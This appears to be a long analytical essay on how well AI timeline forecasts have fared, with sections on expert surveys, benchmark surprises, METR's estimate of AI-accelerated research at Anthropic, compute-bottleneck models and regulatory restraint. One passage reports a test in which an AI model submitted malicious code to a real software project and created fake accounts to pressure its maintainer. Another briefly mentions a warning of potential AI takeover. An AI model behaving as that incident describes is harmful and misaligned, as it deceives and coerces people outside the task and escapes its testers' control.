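Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole set with the 15 predictions that had already failed, and thought the resemblance "uncanny". But a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, so the failed group consists of old predictions with short horizons. Their similarity to newer predictions is therefore weaker evidence that the newer ones will fail than it seems. A habit of saying "in twenty years" doesn't guarantee failure either. Someone who has said it every year since 1960 has been wrong many times, but if human-level AI arrives in 2030, their 2010 prediction will have been right.

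### Asking researchers directly

Surveys also reach people who would never publish a prediction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) ran a poll in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The 50% date was around thirty years away at the time, later than the dates around which public predictions cluster.

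Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has run the largest surveys. It asked people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, and received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The combined forecast of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The even-chance date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023.

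Unlike a date that always stays twenty years away, the forecast date stood still for six years and then moved much earlier. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the last two surveys, and probably explains much of the change. Almost all the questions were identical in the three surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording does not explain it. The 2023 survey did invite researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two, so different respondents may account for part of it. The last two forecasts came from the same profession about a year apart, and at least one of them was far off.

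The wording of a survey question affects the forecast more than the year of the survey does, as shown by the gap in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* between the dates for all tasks and all occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range conveys the researchers' uncertainty better than the headline date of 2047. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that "every task" is a very high bar because it includes physical work as well as thinking. A machine that could do all office work but not repair a roof would not meet it.

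Some answers look like guesses because the numbers are so round. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave full automation of labour a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200. The same researchers did better on narrow tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that they expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. By 2023, teachers in one German comparison were giving ChatGPT's essays higher marks than students' essays, which makes the delay ratio about 0.7.

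Organisers can also misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked panellists to predict how their fellow panellists would later judge what had happened, but the institute first reported the answers as if they were the panellists' own probabilities. It corrected this after readers complained (see the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*).

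AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "sooner than we thought", has since reported the results of a 2024 survey. Forecasts on public sites have shifted even more. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, the estimated wait for general AI has fallen from 50 years to about five. Forecasters have changed their minds, but only events can show whether the new dates are better than the old ones.

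### Earlier than forecast

A few forecasts about narrower abilities can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Four of them were about AI's results on tests. Three covered written benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long texts. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

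| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the olympiad result is scored as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, which would prove little, but they are not four times as strong because better language models drove all of them. The forecasters' one large mistake was to underestimate how quickly these models would improve.

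In the same tournament, the forecasters who expected too little from software were much too hopeful about climate technology, which required building and paying for industrial plants. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

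Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. People who did well on the short-term questions held no consistent view about long-term risks, so their record is no guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust.

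Forecasters who knew about ChatGPT still underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with results. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and that it would score 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel he belonged to. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

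Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed the pace would fall partway back to its old level, but it did not. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On a benchmark where progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who sees a two-point rise and expects another two points will forecast far too low a score. He could have avoided this technical error, since the data to correct it were public.

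Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after introducing it.

Unsolved problems are a better test than benchmarks, because no one can have put the answers in the training data. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress from steady work and money, from "insight", which they thought almost impossible to predict. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind, such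 as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had found with his guidance (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Researchers had forecast that a proof would take thirty years, but it took less than two. That is a delay ratio of about 0.06, lower than that of any biomedical forecast in the earlier tables. The proof was one of many recent results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems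 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

Hardly anyone predicted this. Todd had given a major mathematical result of this kind a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did predict it, in July 2025. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

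### Test scores and the economy

Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too early, and only by a little. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18, a delay ratio of 1 to 3. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, seems to contradict this. In September 2026 it marked only one of its five settled forecasts as correct, the olympiad gold medal. The four misses were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

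The ledger is too harsh on at least two of these people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but added that it might take ten. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 only that agents "may" join the workforce that year. The site also picks the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful. Still, radiologists are not obsolete ten years after Hinton spoke. The successful forecast was about a test, while the forecasts about radiologists, programmers and office workers were about how people work.

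Spending on AI and changes in the whole economy have followed different paths, so economic forecasts also need to be divided. Forecasters underestimated spending. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and that many readers considered extreme, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd adds that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most panellists had expected 4%.

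Most forecasters expected no large effects on output or jobs by now, and Todd finds that there have been none. They deserve only modest credit, because "no large change" is nearly always a safe forecast for a national economy over 18 months. But the result does show that AI can pass a test years earlier than forecast without changing the statistics that people most want to predict. A forecast of transformative AI is about the effect on society, so it may be too early even if every benchmark forecast behind it was too slow.

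### The dates people give in late 2026

The forecasters who give the earliest dates have revised them several times this year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, began 2026 with a median forecast of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, the project's programming milestone. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved this to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August moved its dates slightly earlier again. By November all of the project's forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, would likely arrive in 2027.

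The November change followed a report by the evaluation group METR on how far AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues write that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several simple methods, most of them extending a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because the methods draw on much of the same data, their agreement adds less support than it seems to. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made mistakes.

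A good forecast already includes any predictable change, so its date should be as likely to move later as earlier. Repeated revisions in one direction can therefore be a sign of poor calibration. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates could happen by chance, and the group had moved some of its dates later the previous year. But the pattern fits Todd's finding that even optimistic forecasters gave too little weight to the recent trend.

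Other people moved their dates in the same month. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had earlier put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. That warning can't be scored because "potential" doesn't specify a probability.

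Ege Erdil, a researcher sceptical of the shortest timelines, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029.

| Who | When made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
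| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | likely 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Google DeepMind researchers | April 2025 | AI at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults in non-physical tasks | "plausible" by 2030 |
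| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | median 2050 |

The Google DeepMind entry comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where Shah, Irpan and colleagues use it as a planning assumption and stress that they are highly uncertain. A safety team has good reason to prepare for an early date even if it thinks a later one is more likely, so the entry should not count as a prediction for 2030.

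The *State of AI Report*, a review by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own forecasts each year. Its latest forecast will be hard to grade because the report defines no threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether the forecast can be scored. The report graded its ten forecasts for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, an accuracy of 20% to 70% depending on how the partial successes count.

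Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from timing, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's report. Some comes from forecasting different events, since replacing the best AI researchers is a narrower task than full automation. Definitions cannot explain all of the gap, because Erdil and the AI Futures Project had the same evidence in the same month.

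The end of 2027 will be a better test of the project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher than of its 35–65% forecast, which is compatible with either outcome. If Erdil's 20% and the middle of the project's range, 50%, referred to the same event by the same date, neither outcome would settle which of them forecasts better. The evidence would favour the project by 2.5 to 1 (0.5 to 0.2) if the event happened, and Erdil by 1.6 to 1 (0.8 to 0.5) if it did not.

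## Do the scientific causes of delay apply to AI?

Most of the late biomedical forecasts had the same technical cause. A method worked in a model system, a simpler stand-in such as a lamb or a tadpole, and the forecaster overlooked how much work remained before it could help a person. A sceptic can argue that AI forecasters are repeating the mistake:

1. Success in a model system hides the steps that remain before use in the real case.
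2. AI benchmarks are model systems for the work that people do.
3. The remaining steps will take AI developers about as long as similar steps took biologists.
4. Dates for transformative AI that rest on benchmark results will therefore be years or decades late.

The experiments on frogs, lambs and macaques support the claim about hidden steps. The claims about benchmarks and how long the steps will take depend on how AI research works.

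### Is a benchmark like a lamb?

A treatment that works in lambs still has to work in humans. Flake's device would have to support a baby about half the weight of his smallest lambs, with a less mature brain. An AI company sells the same model it tests, so it faces nothing like a change of species. In mathematics there is hardly any gap between testing and use, because a model can be tested directly on unsolved problems and a computer can check every step of a proof.

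The comparison works better for jobs that are hard to grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR has measured faster progress on "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can mark, but warned that progress on "messy" tasks might not have sped up as much. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. So a high score on a bar exam is weaker evidence that AI can replace lawyers than a solved theorem is that AI can prove theorems.

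AI researchers also have a model system. Training a large model is expensive, so they try ideas on small ones first. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the problem that some of the field's biggest advances, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, pay off only at large scale. A researcher with a small experiment budget could test such an idea, see no benefit and drop it. This is the opposite of the error with artificial wombs, where results in lambs made the technology look closer than it was.

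### How long an attempt takes, and what a failure costs

The boys in Paris began receiving gene therapy in 1999, and the first leukaemia appeared in 2002. Nobody could have found that danger much sooner by working harder, because the cancer needed time to grow. The artificial womb teams face a similar wait, since they must raise a lamb for a year or more to learn whether it develops normally. A large AI training run takes weeks or months, a small experiment takes hours or days, and a company can run many of them at once. AI developers can therefore work through unforeseen problems far faster than doctors can.

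This advantage disappears when reaching the goal is itself a slow process. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes a system that does all the scientific work behind a technology that changes society. If that technology is a medicine, doctors will still have to give it to patients and monitor them for years, however quickly the AI designed it.

Failures also delay AI less, at least for now. Jesse Gelsinger's death and the Paris leukaemias led regulators to scrutinise or suspend trials across gene therapy. A failed training run wastes money and computer time, but developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. However, a capable model can harm people outside the laboratory during a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software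 project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. If such incidents become more serious, developers will need more containment and review, and each attempt will take longer.

Forecasters of AI have better measurements, too. The obvious measure of progress on artificial wombs is how long an animal survives on the device, and that barely changed in thirty years, although the animals' health improved greatly. AI developers have dozens of test scores, which have risen quickly, but the tests soon become less useful. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that test questions have leaked into training data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

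Money helps AI more directly than it helped gene therapy. In 1995 a review for the US National Institutes of Health recommended that gene therapy return to basic research, because more trials with poor vectors would not have fixed the vectors. An AI company can buy more chips and train a larger model, and Sarma and colleagues note that the link between computing power and performance has been regular enough to help forecasters. But the cost of progress keeps rising. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that just keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and no budget can grow that way indefinitely.

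The claim that the remaining steps in AI will take as long as those in biology is therefore weak for software and mathematics, but much stronger for anything that depends on patients, factories or robots.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of building new AI systems, so progress in AI can speed up further progress. A cloned sheep, by contrast, does not help anyone clone the next one. The nearest biomedical parallel is DNA sequencing, where better machines helped researchers in many fields but did not design their successors.

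The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not try those models themselves.

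METR's main public measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It could include models that the company never released because it knew when most employees had gained access to them. The result depends on how one does the analysis:

- In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
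- That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the test items are give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found most of them fitted the data about equally well.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

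METR also had other evidence, and most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Attributing the change to AI is harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

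Outsiders cannot check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR, however, took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. Unpublished evidence mattered in gene therapy, where researchers failed to report most of the serious side effects in adenovirus trials as the rules required. In Anthropic's case, METR read the unpublished evidence and reached a stronger conclusion than the company had. Anthropic had reported publicly in August that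 AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much more productive researchers must have become if AI doubled the pace of progress. The estimate has three steps:

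1. Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms improved faster, their rate of improvement must have risen by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
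3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After several months at the faster pace, each new one takes more work, so the speed-up in labour now has to be about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. The match is weaker support than it looks, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and workers are poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) had reached a much lower figure in July. Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code, and if coding had taken half of their time, the same kind of formula gives a speed-up of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumed that AI helped only with code.

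As with the mathematics forecasts, people close to the subject had expected slower progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times but the effect on overall AI progress at only about 1.15. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.

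### Compute, data and physical work

A doubled pace could lead to further doublings, or it could be a one-time gain. People who doubt the shortest timelines expect a shortage to prevent further doublings, most likely a shortage of computing power for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this disagreement into a model. Suppose that an AI can replace human researchers, and the company cannot get more chips. The quality of its algorithms, A, then improves at the rate

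θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where K is the computing power for research and L is labour, including copies of the AI. The symbol θ sets the overall scale. The exponent φ (phi) describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort when many researchers work at once. F combines computing power and labour, and the argument turns on how well one can replace the other.

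If more thinking can replace experiments, for instance through better experimental design, extra AI researchers keep adding to progress. Runaway growth is then possible if φ + λ is greater than 1, which it may be. If every idea still needs a large test run, researchers end up waiting for computers, and runaway growth requires φ alone to be greater than 1. In that case, human researchers could have started it without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

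Whitfill and Wu used the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how readily labour can replace computing power. They measured this by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when labour can readily replace computing power. Their basic version gave 2.58. Another version, which assumes that experiments must grow as the leading models grow, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace computing power at all. The data can't settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and they had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a later model that leaves out these bottlenecks, so it can't answer the objection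 either.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most relevant evidence on the question, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Bottlenecks are also easy to miss in advance, as researchers working on pig organs found.

In September 2026 Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR's data showed that at least one company had sped up a lot, mostly because of AI, so he may have underestimated the loop. But a doubled pace does not refute him, because a loop can speed up research and still be too weak to sustain itself. By Cotra's reasoning, if ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to keep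 growing just to hold the new pace. Anthropic's rate of improvement during 2027 will help show whether the loop is strong enough, particularly if the company's computing power grows no faster than before.

Data could also run short, though Davidson argues that this would not stop an explosion. The limits on physical work are harder to overcome because robots have to handle real objects in real time. Ege Erdil, who doubts the shortest timelines, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, compares this with the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in the same year. If both are right, superintelligence will arrive at about the time robots can do simple jobs at human speed.

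### Ten steps multiplied together

Biomedical forecasters overlooked steps, so an obvious remedy is to list every step and estimate the chance of each. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) did this for AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

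The event they forecast is harder to reach than transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it. It requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed that AI at scale. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | not reached, but progress has been faster than forecast |
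| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not reached |
| Running cost below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | no system does a whole person's work, so nobody can score it |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | not reached |
| Massive growth in production of chips and power | 46% | under way |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | none so far |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | none so far |
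| No derailment by war | 70% | none so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | none so far |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | none so far |
| All ten | 0.4% | due in 2043 |

The forecast has 16 years left to run. Events have not contradicted it, but they have weakened some of its parts. The low figure for running cost rests partly on how much computing a human brain does, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called very uncertain, and partly on slow progress in hardware. Better algorithms reduce the computing a task needs, and METR's assessment suggests that algorithms are now improving much faster than in 2023. Data centres are also using more electricity, and the International Energy Agency expects their use to double by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how much computing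 AGI needs.

If a reader now treats the first three steps as certain, the product of the other seven is still only about 10%. To go much higher, the reader must also change the figures for robots, chips and the five derailments. There is a good reason to change the derailment figures, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted an event as a derailment if it pushed AGI past 2043. A war that caused a five-year delay would do that to a technology due in 2040, but not to one due in 2030. If AI is arriving earlier than they expected, all five risks are smaller.

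Multiplying is correct arithmetic when each probability takes the earlier successes into account. It goes wrong when:

- **Steps share a cause.** If two steps each have a 50% chance and the same breakthrough would deliver both, the chance of both is 50%, although multiplying the separate figures gives 25%.
- **A step is unnecessary.** A minority of RAND's 1964 panel thought that correcting genes would first require gestation outside the body, but doctors treated children after birth instead.
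- **The list is long and each estimate is cautious.** Ten steps at 90% give 35%, and ten steps at 60% give 0.6%. A forecaster who avoids figures near 100% can reach a tiny number just by dividing the same work into more pieces.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected these objections. They wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer, but that they had kept their steps generic and their probabilities conditional. Assuming that AGI was on its way, they raised some probabilities and lowered others, such as the chance of avoiding war. Their step about learning is the most doubtful. An AI that took five years to learn a job at human speed could pass the skill to a million copies in a day, so it may not need to learn faster than people do.

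Multiplying the probabilities of each step would have worked better for biologists. If Flake's three-year forecast for a human trial had depended on four tasks finishing on time, each with a 70% chance, the chance of meeting it would have been 24%. A regulator would have required all four tasks, so researchers could not have skipped any.

### From ability to output

A gene therapy can win approval and still reach hardly anyone, as Casgevy did in its first two years. With AI, by contrast, workers took it up quickly, but its effect on what they produce is hard to find.

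METR has tried to measure that effect in programmers by randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI. In a later round, ten of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Anderson's 1990 gene therapy trial was also hard to interpret, because the girls were taking the replacement enzyme at the same time.

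Other studies from 2026 measured output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not later undo a larger share of them. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to build and find customers, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps.

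The effect is even harder to see in the national figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Price, manufacturing and the burden on patients delayed the use of approved gene therapies, and better therapies have not removed those obstacles. Better AI might remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. If a model could review code, test the product and deal with customers, a company would have less need to reorganise its staff around it. Factories took decades to gain from electric motors partly because people had to redesign the work, and an AI that could do the redesign could shorten the delay. Today's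 models seldom take over a whole job, so the 2026 productivity figures cannot show how long the delay would be if they did.

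## Could law or public refusal delay AI as it delayed cloning?

Companies that are slow to change how they work can delay AI's effects, but governments and the public can also hold a technology back deliberately. Bans probably explain a growing part of why nobody has cloned a person, so AI forecasters have to consider whether governments or the public could similarly delay AI, and for how long.

### The belief that nobody could stop cloning

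Around 2000, many people thought public refusal could not stop human cloning. Dave Karpf, who studies media and technology at George Washington University, reread *WIRED* magazine's coverage of the subject from 1997 to 2002 for a 2024 essay. The magazine's writers kept telling readers that cloning was coming whatever governments did. In 1998 it printed an essay by Richard Seed, the physicist who had announced a cloning clinic, which ended with "There's no way you can stop science." On its February 2001 cover, the magazine promised that someone would clone a human within 12 months, a forecast whose delay ratio is now at least 25. Michael Bishop, who ran the animal-cloning company Infigen, told the magazine that somebody had probably cloned a human already because it was "too bloody easy".

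Karpf thinks the idea of a lone genius who breaks the rules misled these writers. A real team at a university would have had to lie to its ethics board and falsify its annual reports. Every member would have risked a career on a method that took 277 attempts to produce one sheep. Private investors wouldn't have funded the project either, because they avoid basic research until somebody can estimate the odds of success. Karpf concludes that calling a technology inevitable changes the question from "if" to "when", and says people should be equally suspicious when AI executives make the same claim.

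Karpf is right about the failed forecasts but overstates the role of refusal, since cloning monkeys was legal and still progressed slowly. A lone rule-breaker can also succeed when the method is easy enough, as He Jiankui did with edited embryos. Karpf's point about money also weakens the parallel with AI, because governments could hold back human cloning by withholding grants, but private companies pay for most AI research.

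### Technologies that people left alone

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for cases that fit a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on other people. Heninger studied three, which Rick Korzekwa summarised in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*:

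- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could reduce global warming, with benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Safety rules raised the cost of building a plant in the United States about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran such a trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

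Some of these delays have lasted decades. American companies did not finish any reactor begun after 1978 until 2023. Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can stall one field for about fifty years while the rest of society carries on as before. Heninger also lists the cloning of elite soldiers as something nobody has done, but this is a poor example because no army has had a method for producing a healthy clone of an adult.

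Matthijs Maas, who works on the law and governance of AI, has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies being delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which still need investigation. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because unbuilt technologies become footnotes, while failures of arms control are easy to remember. Old forecasts have the reverse bias, because people remember the striking failures and forget the cautious answers.

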